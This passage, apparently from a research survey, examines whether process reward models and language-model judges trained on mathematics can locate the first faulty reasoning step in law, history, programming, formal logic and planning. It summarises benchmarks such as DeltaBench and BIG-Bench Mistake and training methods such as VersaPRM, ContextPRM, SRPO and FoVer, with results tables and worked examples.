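The Qwen PRM's gains in law and history each amount to less than one question, which is worth about 0.7 points. Three other open math PRMs did no better, each gaining at most half a point on average in the nine subjects furthest from mathematics (the last nine in the table). With best-of-N, the open math PRMs did not beat a majority vote in any subject outside mathematics.

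A PRM can only help if some of the sampled solutions are right, so a small gain could mean that few of them were. That doesn't explain the small gain in law, because VersaPRM gained 7.9 points on the same questions. It may partly explain the small gain in history, where even VersaPRM gained only 1.5 points.

Scores for locating wrong steps show a similar decline outside mathematics. On MR-Ben, a benchmark of labelled solutions in several subjects, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports F1 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B of 55.5 in mathematics, 36.4 in physics and 22.8 in biology. Choosing among candidate programs may be an exception. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that math-trained PRMs did about as well at this task as PRMs trained on code.

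### Training on fourteen subjects

To build VersaPRM's training data, Zeng and colleagues drew 5,750 other questions from MMLU-Pro and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 solutions to each. They dropped solutions that were too long or had no readable answer, which left 84,098. They then had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, look for the first step in each solution that was false, hard to verify, off-topic or a dead end. It found such a step in 47,163 solutions, and the team discarded everything after that step.

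The labelling model also saw the correct answer. When the team checked 90 solutions by hand, they agreed with 83% of the model's "no error" verdicts and 70% of its "error" verdicts. When the model had neither the correct answer nor the definitions of good and bad steps, agreement with its "no error" verdicts fell to 7%. The team removed both aids at once, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

VersaPRM's gains could come from the new subjects, from more training data, or from training on MMLU-Pro's format. To separate these, Zeng and colleagues trained two more PRMs on equal amounts of the new data, one on only mathematics questions and the other on a random mix of subjects. The PRM trained on the mix chose better answers outside mathematics and slightly better ones in mathematics. The amount of data and the format were the same for both, so the variety of subjects evidently helped.

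The amount of training data also matters. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a separate PRM on each of the 14 subjects and tested it only on that subject. These PRMs did much worse than one trained on all the subjects, which had far more examples to learn from.

Zeng and colleagues also trained plain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the new data without first training it on the mathematical labels. The resulting PRM was worse than VersaPRM in mathematics but about as good in other subjects, so learning to score mathematical steps first contributed little to VersaPRM's performance there. Starting from a PRM built on a Qwen mathematics model gave worse results, which the team attributes to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge.

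VersaPRM also improved selection among solutions written by a larger Llama model and, slightly, among law solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But its training data covered every subject in the test, so these gains do not show that a PRM can work on subjects it was not trained on.

### Training on the links between steps

A PRM might generalise better if it learned how steps fit together instead of facts about each subject. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ContextPRM*, using VersaPRM's training solutions. Their PRM receives only the question, the previous step and the current step, whereas an ordinary PRM receives the whole solution so far. They also had GPT-4o mini relabel the solutions under new criteria, which counted a step as bad if it contained a factual or calculation error, misread the problem, committed a logical fallacy or led away from the solution.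 The new labels placed the first error earlier in 42.8% of the solutions, including a quarter of the solutions that had no error under the old labels.

Weighted voting with ContextPRM scored 5.4 points higher than majority voting across all subjects and 6.5 points higher in the nine furthest from mathematics. In those nine subjects, Zhang and colleagues measured gains of 2.2 points for VersaPRM and 0.5 for math PRMs. Zeng and colleagues had reported a gain of 3.3 points for VersaPRM in the same subjects, so ContextPRM's lead over it is probably three to four points. In mathematics, ContextPRM scored 2.2 points lower than VersaPRM.

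Outside mathematics and the subjects close to it, the new labels alone added 0.8 points to VersaPRM's result and the new input format alone added 1.1, but together they added 4.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels and format have to match, because a PRM that sees only two neighbouring steps needs labels about the link between them.

They also trained PRMs on one subject at a time and tested each on all 14. This tests generalisation better because most of the subjects were new to each PRM.

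| Training subject | Average gain over majority vote |
|---|---|
| Psychology | +3.6 |
| Philosophy | +3.4 |
| Health | +2.9 |
| Physics | +1.7 |
| History | +1.2 |

According to *ContextPRM*, VersaPRM's comparable gain was 2.7 points, so a PRM trained only on psychology or philosophy did better than one trained on everything in the ordinary way. Skill at scoring steps can evidently transfer from one subject to another. Zhang and colleagues argue that psychology and philosophy teach more about logic, while history and physics depend more on knowledge. That is an odd description of physics, and their other explanation is more convincing for that subject. The PRM they started from had already trained on mathematics, so physics had less to add.

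ContextPRM probably judges more than how steps fit together. One of the published examples asks which vitamin the body needs for beta-oxidation, a process that breaks down fatty acids. The correct answer is riboflavin, but the solution calls biotin a crucial cofactor and gives it as the answer. VersaPRM gave the false step a score of 0.98, and ContextPRM gave it 0.01. The step fits with those around it, so spotting the mistake requires knowledge of biochemistry. Since the new labels still count factual errors as bad, ContextPRM probably learned to use its base model's knowledge too.

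### Choosing the right answer and finding the wrong step

A step scorer can succeed at one of two tasks, answer selection and error localization, and fail at the other, as an invented example shows. The question is how many chromosomes a human sperm cell normally has, and the correct answer is 23.

| Step | Solution A | Score | Solution B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human body cells have 46 chromosomes. | 0.95 | Human body cells have 48 chromosomes. | 0.80 |
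| 2 | Mitosis halves this number when sperm form. | 0.85 | Meiosis halves this number when sperm form. | 0.90 |
| 3 | A sperm cell therefore has 23. | 0.45 | A sperm cell therefore has 24. | 0.05 |

The first error in solution A is step 2, because meiosis, not mitosis, halves the chromosome number. The first error in solution B is step 1, because human body cells have 46 chromosomes. The lowest step scores are 0.45 for A and 0.05 for B, so the PRM prefers A and gets the right answer. But if a score below 0.5 counts as an error, the PRM wrongly flags step 3 as the first error in both solutions. A PRM that found both errors might score each solution 0.05, and would then have no basis for choosing between them.

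ContextPRM made the same kind of mistake on a real law question. A man at a football game argues with a group of three friends. One of them punches him, and one of the three hits him on the head with a bottle, but he doesn't know which one. He can claim damages for the head injury from the man who punched him, because the three acted in concert. In one solution, step 1 wrongly says he can't. ContextPRM gave that step 0.88 and the next step 0.26. In another solution, the first error is in step 2, which got 0.98, and step 3 got 0.49. ContextPRM marked down both wrong solutions, which is what selecting between answers requires, but each time it gave the low score to the step after the first error. VersaPRM gave every step in both solutions at least 0.89.

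Lee and colleagues provide broader evidence that a model can choose good answers without finding the wrong step. Using the same MMLU-Pro data, they compared PRMs with ORMs, which learn only from final answers. A PRM that only outputs scores chose better answers than the matching ORM in mathematics, but the two did about equally well across the 14 subjects. The best selector overall was an ORM that writes out its own check of a solution before judging it.

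They say PRMs lose their advantage outside mathematics because the model-made step labels are noisy and the solutions are long. If a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will reject about 10% of sound five-step solutions but 45% of sound thirty-step solutions.

Their PRMs also did badly on ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. But that test checked only whether the final answer was right, so a PRM that detected the wrong step and rejected the solution got no credit. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns of the opposite problem, that PRMs can get inflated selection scores by tolerating flawed steps behind right answers. Developers who optimise only for selection push their PRMs towards judging the final answer. Flawed steps of this kind are also hard to catch.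 In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) planted 60 misstated rules behind correct engineering answers, and none of the four language models they used as judges flagged more than about a third.

*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that PRMs gave longer steps higher scores even when the extra words added nothing. Correcting VersaPRM for this length bias improved its choice of answers in all six MMLU-Pro subject groups tested, including biology and philosophy.

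On VersaPRM's data, a direct test of localization gives weaker results than the selection tests. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes a PRM trained on 67,337 of the labelled solutions and tested on 8,360 others. It located the first error in 77% of flawed solutions but accepted only 36% of sound ones, for a localization F1 of 49.5. A PRM that had learned only whether each solution contained an error scored 46.0. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* reports the opposite weakness for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on MR-Ben's biology questions, where it accepted 86% of sound solutions but located only 13% of the errors. The F1 of 49.5 may be too high, because a random split of the solutions puts many of the same questions in both training and test data. The labels also come from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so the score measures agreement with that model and not with human experts.

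## Faulty reasoning steps in programming

Tests can check a program's output but not the reasoning that led to the program, where the first mistake may lie. Repeating the mathematical results may therefore be harder in programming than the ease of running tests suggests. PRMs trained on mathematics can still choose well among programs, but it is much less clear whether longer reasoning helps a model find the faulty step. Reasoning models did badly on the main early benchmark for this, even in mathematics. All of this work concerns the reasoning behind a single program, not the longer runs of coding agents.

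### Why a failed test does not locate the faulty thought

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ReCode* that a program can fail because of a missing import even when the reasoning behind it is sound, or happen to pass its tests when the reasoning is flawed. An invented variation on one of their cases, about perfect squares, shows both problems. The task is to write a function that returns True if an integer n is a perfect square and False otherwise.

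| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | A negative number is never a perfect square, so return False for it. | Every input has a square root, so take r, the root rounded down. |
| Step 2 | For any other input, take r, the square root rounded down. | If n is a perfect square, then r × r equals n. |
| Step 3 | Return True if r × r equals n, and False otherwise. | Return True if r × r equals n, and False otherwise. |
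| Code | Follows the steps, but does not import the mathematics library | Follows the steps and imports the library |
| Tests on 0, 15 and 16 | Crashes on all three | Passes all three |
| First wrong step | None | Step 1 |

Judged by the tests, A is wrong and B is right, but only B's reasoning contains a mistake.

Adding −4 to the tests makes B crash. The error message identifies a line of code, but a person or a model still has to trace that line back to step 1. This is easy with three steps but much harder with a chain of thought that runs to thousands of words and includes several abandoned plans. Many real solutions also simply leave out negative numbers, rather than claiming that every number has a square root. No single step is false in these solutions, so annotators have to decide which one should have dealt with the missing case.

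In the original case, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewards only for test results and formatting overlooked negative numbers, so its program passed the basic tests but failed a stricter set. The same model, trained with an extra reward for good reasoning, handled negative numbers at the start.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether judges can recognise flawed reasoning about code. A Qwen coding model wrote 50 solutions to each of a set of programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o, and then two of the researchers, checked whether the reasoning was sound and whether the program followed it. The team dropped solutions whose program departed from the reasoning and made 219 pairs from the rest, each with one sound and one flawed piece of reasoning about the same problem. The next table compares the judges' accuracy on these pairs with their accuracy on the code part of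 RewardBench, where they choose between a correct and an incorrect program. Guessing gives 50% on both.

| Judge | Sound or flawed reasoning | Correct or incorrect program |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.9% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.7% | 98.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.7% | 77.6% |
| Fan and colleagues' own 7B reward model | 62.6% | 88.6% |

DeepSeek-V3 picked the correct program almost every time but the sound argument only two-thirds of the time. Memorisation may explain part of this difference, because the RewardBench programs come from an old public benchmark that models may have seen in training. The judges are old, and they only had to choose the better argument, not locate the error in the other one.

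### DeltaBench

DeltaBench, from *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), tests whether judges can find the flaw itself. It uses 1,236 long chains of thought from three early reasoning models: QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of these, 562 deal with mathematics, 373 with programming, 154 with physics, chemistry or biology, and 147 with general reasoning such as logic puzzles. The programming problems include contest questions, data analysis and web development.

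The chains average about 4,400 tokens (words or parts of words), so labelling every small step is impractical. GPT-4 instead grouped the steps into sections, one per subtask, averaging 16 per chain. Annotators with master's or doctoral degrees marked each section as right or wrong and noted where any error began. They also marked whether each section helped to reach the answer, and about 27% did not. When a model reconsidered its work, this failed to lead to the right answer about two thirds of the time. A judge therefore has to read a lot of text that does not affect the result.

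Most of the mistakes in the programming chains had little to do with programming languages. Reasoning errors made up 21.5% and misunderstandings of the problem 12.6%, while errors in syntax, functions or data types made up 11.8%. Another 16.7% were formal errors, such as wrong symbols or bad formatting.

He and colleagues selected chains that were likely to contain errors, so DeltaBench is a weak test for false alarms on sound solutions. Its score also differs from localization F1, because the judge has to list every wrong section. If a chain has two wrong sections and the judge names four sections, only one of them correctly, the judge has found 50% of the errors and 25% of its flags are correct. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, or 33%. The scores below are averages over chains.

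| Judge | Math | Programming | Science | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 37.6 | 43.1 | 45.5 | 42.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.3 | 38.0 | 46.0 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4o | 28.6 | 28.5 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.0 | 27.7 | 27.4 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 24.2 | 29.3 | 34.8 | 35.9 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 22.2 | 28.1 | 33.1 | 35.9 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 16.7 | 21.7 | 20.4 | 26.9 |
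| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 22.3 | 31.4 | 33.8 | 24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 13.0 | 23.6 | 15.1 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (PRM) | 29.6 | 23.8 | 31.1 | 34.2 |

Of the 17 critic models that He and colleagues tested, 16 scored higher on programming than on mathematics, and GPT-4o scored about the same on both. These F1 scores are only roughly comparable between fields, because they also depend on how many sections are wrong.

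Reasoning models had no advantage. In programming, even Llama-3.1-8B, a small non-reasoning model, scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 (32.2 against 29.3). The closest comparison is between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base model. R1 scored about 3 points lower than V3 in mathematics, 1.6 points higher in programming, and 7 to 8 points higher in the other two fields. Because R1 showed no gain in mathematics, a transfer ratio would not be meaningful here.

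That result conflicts with ProcessBench, where o1-mini scored 26 points higher than GPT-4o. On DeltaBench it scored 12 points lower than GPT-4o in mathematics and 7 points lower in programming, so its weakness was not specific to code. When He and colleagues examined the weaker judges' answers, they found that the small models distilled from R1 often solved the problem themselves instead of judging the solution. R1 and o1-preview also sometimes ignored the instructions, and o1-preview often assumed that a solution was correct without checking it properly. These are failures to do the task at all, and better instruction-following could remove them without any improvement in finding errors.

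Critics also scored markedly lower on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. The scores of PRMs, which assess one section at a time, varied less with length. In results that He and colleagues report for all fields together, GPT-4 Turbo identified the first error in 57% of cases, GPT-4o in 37%, DeepSeek-V3 in 32% and DeepSeek-R1 in 30%.

All of these judges date from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current reasoning models find faulty steps in code.

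### Choosing programs with a PRM trained on mathematics

The best PRM on DeltaBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 6 points lower on programming than on mathematics, although most critics scored higher on programming. Chen and colleagues measured how well PRMs choose among complete programs and reached a more favourable conclusion.

The team trained two PRMs, one for mathematics and one for code, from the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The mathematical PRM's training data came from PRM800K and from Math-Shepherd, a set of solutions with automatically generated step labels. Several language models checked these labels, and the team kept only steps for which all the models agreed on where the error was. For the code PRM, language models wrote reasoning and programs for tasks from three programming collections, and a language model then labelled the steps.

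Three other models wrote candidate programs for each problem in four benchmarks, and each PRM picked the program it scored highest. It chose from eight candidates per problem from the two Qwen coding models and four from QwQ. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Programs written by | One program | Majority vote | PRM trained on math | PRM trained on code |
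|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematical PRM did better than the code PRM in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, worse in 2 and equally well in 2. Many of these differences were small. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python tasks, the mathematical PRM's lead with the 32B model was 2.5 points, or four problems. The largest gain over a majority vote was on LiveCodeBench, where the mathematical PRM raised the 7B model's score from 15.6 to 22.6 and the code PRM raised it to 18.7. With QwQ's programs the gains were much smaller, and on BigCodeBench neither PRM did better than a majority vote.

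These results show that a PRM trained on mathematics can be useful for code, which was not the case for law or history. They are weaker evidence that training on mathematics is as good as training on code. The mathematical labels were strictly filtered and some came from humans, while the code labels came from a language model, so the code PRM may have lost its advantage because its labels were worse.

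Chen and colleagues suggest that the mathematical PRM transfers because it gives higher scores to similar patterns of reasoning in both fields. To test this, they fed answers to mathematics and code problems into a reference model, measured how much each of its weights contributed to processing them, and compared the results for the two fields. The similarity was 26.8 without selection by a PRM, about 29 when a PRM had selected the answers in one field, and 31.0 when it had selected them in both. They also give an example in which an answer that stops to rethink gets a higher score.

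The increase fits their explanation, but it has other possible causes. Selected answers are more often correct, and correct answers in the two fields may resemble each other more than incorrect ones do, however they are selected. Comparing the selected answers with randomly chosen correct ones would help separate these effects. If the PRM does reward rethinking as such, it has learned to recognize a sign of careful work rather than to find errors.

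The code experiment can't settle that question because it counts working programs and does not check which steps received low scores. Some search methods make more use of step scores. Beam search keeps only the most promising unfinished solutions after each step, and Monte Carlo tree search explores a tree of partial solutions, returning more often to branches that have done well. Chen and colleagues compared these methods only in mathematics, where tree search solved the most problems with plenty of computation, but picking the best of several complete solutions worked better when time was short.

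### Models that look for their own mistakes

A model that can find the first error in its own failed program could restart from there instead of from the beginning. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, built a training method on this idea, which they call Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO):

1. The model writes its solution as a series of separate thoughts.
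2. If the solution fails, the same model receives its thoughts as a numbered list, learns that the result is wrong, and names the first faulty thought.
3. The model restarts just before that thought and writes several new continuations.
4. Training reinforces the continuations that do better than the others on the tests.

They trained OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, with SRPO on 383 medium-difficulty LiveCodeBench problems. They also trained it with restarts at a random thought, and with GRPO, a standard method that always starts from the beginning. SRPO reached a higher pass rate than either, and matched their pass rates with a half to a third of the training. The training and test problems were the same, but they kept some of each problem's tests out of training.

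The team then compared the trained model's choices with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. About half of its restarts came at or before the step that Opus identified, which removed the error, and the rest came too late to remove it. This result is close to chance. If the model and Opus each picked one of 17 thoughts (the average number) at random, the model's choice would be at or before Opus's 53% of the time.

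The restart outcomes are better evidence. At least one of four new continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the restart came early enough, compared with 16.3% when it came too late. This suggests that finding the right place matters, although an earlier restart also leaves more of the solution open to change. The comparison with random restarts has the same problem, because SRPO mostly restarted in the early to middle part of a solution. Restarting at the same positions without reading the solution would show how much of the benefit comes from locating the error.

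The model also did almost no visible reasoning when it looked for its mistakes, and in 98% of cases it replied with only a step number. The result is therefore closer to a measurement with thinking off, and doesn't show how much a long check would help.

For mathematics, Samanta and colleagues report how many problems the trained models solved, but not how well they located errors. They trained OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on 500. SRPO scored slightly lower than random restarts with both models (24.8 against 26.1 for OLMo, 25.5 against 25.7 for Qwen). On another competition, HMMT, SRPO scored higher with OLMo (15.6 against 10.0) and lower with Qwen (6.7 against 7.8). Scores varied by a few points between training runs, so these results don't clearly favour either method. Choosing the restart point thus had a clearer benefit in code than in competition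 mathematics, although testing on the training problems may have inflated the code result.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, measured localization outside code. Eight models looked for errors in their own answers to mathematics, science and commonsense questions. When they had written their reasoning as separate thoughts, 60 to 80% of their restarts came at or before the first error, compared with 30 to 45% for ordinary continuous reasoning. The higher range is above the rate of one half measured in code, but the two experiments used different models and reference judges. The earlier prompt also asked the model to examine each thought and explain the error, while OLMo mostly gave only a number.

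Models may be worse at judging their own reasoning than that of other models. On DeltaBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own chains of thought than on those of other models, and QwQ and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking also scored lower on their own.

### From code to logic

Gains might also carry over from code to other fields. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, to judge programs as well as write them. In 80% of the training examples, the model wrote a program and received a reward based on the share of tests the program passed. In the other 20%, it judged whether a finished program solved a given problem correctly and received a reward if its verdict matched the label.

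On LiveCodeBench, the 4B model's score rose to 59.0, 4.8 points above the original model and 2.4 above a version trained only on writing programs. On logic problems from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Critique-Coder scored 6.1 points higher than the original model and also beat the version trained only on writing programs. Practice in judging code therefore seems to have helped with logic, even though the training data contained no logic problems.

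However, the logic test measured how well the model solved problems, not how well it judged solutions. The model was also trained only to judge whole programs, not to locate errors, and the labels it learned from were approximate. Ruan and colleagues labelled a program correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, because slow tests sometimes timed out and made correct programs look wrong. A program like B in the perfect-square example, which fails only on negative numbers, could pass nine tests out of ten and count as correct. Training on such labels therefore does little to teach a model to look for missed edge cases.

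Fan and colleagues' 7B reward model showed a larger transfer from code to mathematics. They trained it on pairs of better and worse reasoning about programming problems. A language model created the pairs by improving one version or inserting flaws into the other. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 65.8% before training to 99.8% afterwards, compared with 78.5% for DeepSeek-V3. But it picked the sound argument in only 62.6% of the LiveCodeBench pairs, which are closer to its training data. The right and wrong solutions in the mathematics pairs may therefore differ in some obvious way, such as style, that a judge can detect without finding the mistake.

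## Formal logic as a test and as a source of training labels

Tests on code can't locate the faulty reasoning behind it, but in formal logic a program can check every step. Researchers can therefore make thousands of exact step labels without paying annotators. They use these labels to test judges and to train judges that will later check reasoning in ordinary prose. Training on formal steps helps with informal ones, but judges trained mainly on these labels still locate few errors, especially in fields that depend on outside knowledge.

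### How a program checks a deduction

Suppose that a problem gives five facts and asks whether the blinds are down:

- The heating is on.
- If the heating is on, the radiators are hot.
- If the radiators are hot, the room is warm.
- If the sun is shining, the room is warm.
- If the sun is shining, the blinds are down.

A model reaches the answer "yes" in four steps. For each step, a solver checks whether the facts the step uses and the negation of its conclusion can all be true together. If they can't, the conclusion follows from those facts.

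| Step | Statements to make true together | Possible? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The heating is on, so the radiators are hot. | Heating on; if heating on, radiators hot; radiators not hot | No | Accepted |
| 2. The radiators are hot, so the room is warm. | Radiators hot; if radiators hot, room warm; room not warm | No | Accepted |
| 3. The room is warm, so the sun is shining. | Room warm; if sun shining, room warm; sun not shining | Yes | Rejected |
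| 4. The sun is shining, so the blinds are down. | Sun shining; if sun shining, blinds down; blinds not down | No | Accepted |

Step 3 fails because it applies the rule about the sun backwards, and the solver finds a case where the room is warm on a cloudy day. Step 4 passes because it is checked as if step 3 were true, and the blinds would be down if the sun were shining. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also labels each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) instead treats everything after a failed step as invalid. The first error is step 3 under both conventions.

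Formal checking takes little compute. Kamoi and colleagues used the solver Z3 to label all their logic data in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs, took about three seconds per step.

However, the reasoning must already be in formal notation. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports an attempt to get a model to write a complete Lean proof after its ordinary reasoning. The model earned a reward on 14% of one set of logic problems and 4% of another. The few proofs that passed often consisted of a single command that had little to do with the written reasoning.

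### An early benchmark, rerun with reasoning models

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake. *FaithSieve* (2026) credits it as the first explicit test of locating the first mistake. It contains 2,186 chains of thought by Google's PaLM 2 on five simple, artificial tasks. Annotators without special training agreed almost perfectly on the four tasks they labelled, and a program labelled most of the fifth. GPT-4, the best of five models, was right 53% of the time.

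*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The figures are percentages of chains judged correctly.

| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
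| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Closing brackets | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

The two Qwen models are separately trained versions of one model, so comparing them is close to testing the same model with and without thinking. The thinking version scored less than a point higher on arithmetic and object tracking, where the non-thinking version already did well, and 20 to 48 points higher on the remaining tasks. The gain in arithmetic is too small to calculate a useful transfer ratio, but thinking clearly helped outside arithmetic. These gains are larger than most of those in LSR-Ben's logic fields, perhaps because each step here is a small mechanical operation that a judge can repeat.

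The gain in word sorting is probably inflated, because the Instruct model seems to have had trouble with the task itself. It scored 2.8%, while a judge that never reported an error would score 11%. Most of the chains contain a mistake, so the benchmark is also a weak test of false alarms.

Tyen and colleagues also ran an early test of transfer. They trained a small PaLM 2 model to locate mistakes in four of the five tasks and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each task. On four of the five tasks, it did better than a much larger PaLM 2 model that was only prompted. It scored 38% against 18% in object tracking, for example, but 6% against 7% in logical deduction. Some of the improvement may come from learning that most chains contain a mistake, which is true of every task.

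### FoVer: from formal proofs to ordinary problems

Kamoi and colleagues tested a longer jump, from formal notation to ordinary English. Their method, FoVer, works as follows:

1. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve logic problems in formal notation, and Z3 labels each step.
2. Qwen also turns grade-school word problems, each with a proposed answer, into formal statements and writes Isabelle proofs of them. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so the team runs it once per step and marks all the other steps with "sorry", a keyword that makes Isabelle accept them without proof.
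3. The team trains the same two models on 40,000 of these steps, half of them wrong, to answer "correct" or "incorrect" after each step.
4. The resulting PRMs choose among seven solutions to problems in ordinary English, ranking each solution by its lowest-scoring step.

The table compares these PRMs with the same models scoring steps without the training. Language inference means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The BIG-Bench Hard tasks involve schedules, swapped objects and word sorting.

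| Problems | Llama, untrained | Gain | Qwen, untrained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal logic | 48.9 | +1.7 | 54.2 | +2.4 |
| Mathematics | 53.0 | +1.7 | 64.8 | +1.4 |
| Language inference | 47.8 | +7.8 | 58.4 | 0.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 74.0 | +6.0 | 69.7 | +1.0 |
| Academic subjects without mathematics | 56.8 | −2.0 | 58.0 | +2.4 |

The gains in mathematics are small but statistically significant, while those in informal logic are not statistically significant. Llama gained most on tasks unlike its training data, which looks like strong transfer, but Qwen did not show this pattern. Part of Llama's improvement may come from learning to score steps at all, since two Llama PRMs trained on ordinary mathematics also gained 3 to 4 points in language inference. With the newer Qwen3-4B, FoVer's average gain across five benchmarks was only 0.7 points.

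ProcessBench provides more direct evidence that the formal labels taught the models something about telling right steps from wrong ones in ordinary mathematics. Kamoi and colleagues measured how often a PRM scores a randomly chosen correct step higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, for which guessing gives 50%. Training on the formal labels raised this from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen. A PRM can't improve on this measure just by lowering all its scores equally, because that leaves their order unchanged. The measure doesn't show how often a PRM would correctly identify the first wrong step.

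In one example, the question is when Sarah could have gone to an art show, given that someone saw her at the office from 11am to 2pm. One step of a solution wrongly gives 11am to 2pm as the only option that fits. Training lowered Llama's score for that step from 0.94 to 0.06. But training on exact labels can also make a judge too strict for ordinary writing. Llama's score for a harmless step, which rounds 5.444… to 5.44, fell from 1.00 to 0.68.

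### Inserting errors into valid deductions

FoVer uses whatever mistakes the models make, but Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, control where the mistake occurs. They start from a valid symbolic deduction, corrupt one step, and recompute the later steps as if the corrupted one were true. For most error types, a solver confirms that the corrupted conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps. For structural errors, such as circular reasoning, they check the order and direction of the argument instead. They then translate the valid and corrupted deductions into matching English.

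One of the deductions concerns a baker called Monkey Buns, who makes animal-shaped pastries if and only if baking brings him joy. The valid version first establishes that he makes such pastries and then concludes that baking brings him joy. The flawed version omits that first step, so its conclusion has no support. Both versions reach the same correct final answer, but the training data still label the flawed version's error exactly.

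A Llama-3.1-8B model's localization F1 score on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 after training on 5,000 such examples and 19.2 after 20,000. Random guessing would score about 12 on solutions of this length. The untrained model scored below that, probably because it gave nearly every solution the same kind of verdict, and correcting this may account for much of the rise. The final score is above chance but far too low for practical use. More than a third of the inserted errors involve "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both), which mathematical solutions seldom rely on.

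The PRMs did better at choosing answers. On seven benchmarks of logic, language and general knowledge, the average accuracy of the chosen solutions rose from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen. The Qwen PRM also beat a majority vote, which reached 54.0%. It is unclear whether the Llama PRM did, because Chi and Wang report an average of 57.4% for the majority vote, but their figures for the individual benchmarks average 60.9%, which is higher than the PRM's result.

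They also used their symbolic data to test general models on deductions of seven to ten steps.

| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First error found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% |

The gap shows that accuracy on single steps is a poor guide to localization. Chi and Wang conclude that finding the first error is more than ordinary step classification, but the gap can arise without a separate skill, because occasional mistakes on single steps add up here too. A judge that was right about each step 94.1% of the time, independently, would correctly locate a first error at step 5 in 74% of cases, and Gemini did somewhat better than that.

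### Labels from planning problems

A planning problem asks for a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, such as stacking blocks in a given order. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli used a planning program to label about a million such actions. In one of their eleven types of problem, an agent has to switch off the lights in several rooms, and each door breaks once the agent has gone through it. The labels have five levels:

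- 0: the action is impossible, for example because the door is already broken.
- 0.25: the goal is now out of reach, for example because the agent has left a light on in a room that it can't re-enter.
- 0.5: the agent will have to return to an earlier state.
- 0.75: the action is allowed but does not belong to any shortest plan.
- 1: the action belongs to a shortest plan.

These labels are exact, but they measure progress as well as validity. A detour scores below 1 although nothing about it is false.

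Pisano and Navigli translated the problems and actions into English and added them to existing mathematical training data. The table shows localization F1 without and with the planning data. MR-Ben's subjects outside mathematics are biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic.

| Model and mathematical data | ProcessBench | MR-Ben outside mathematics |
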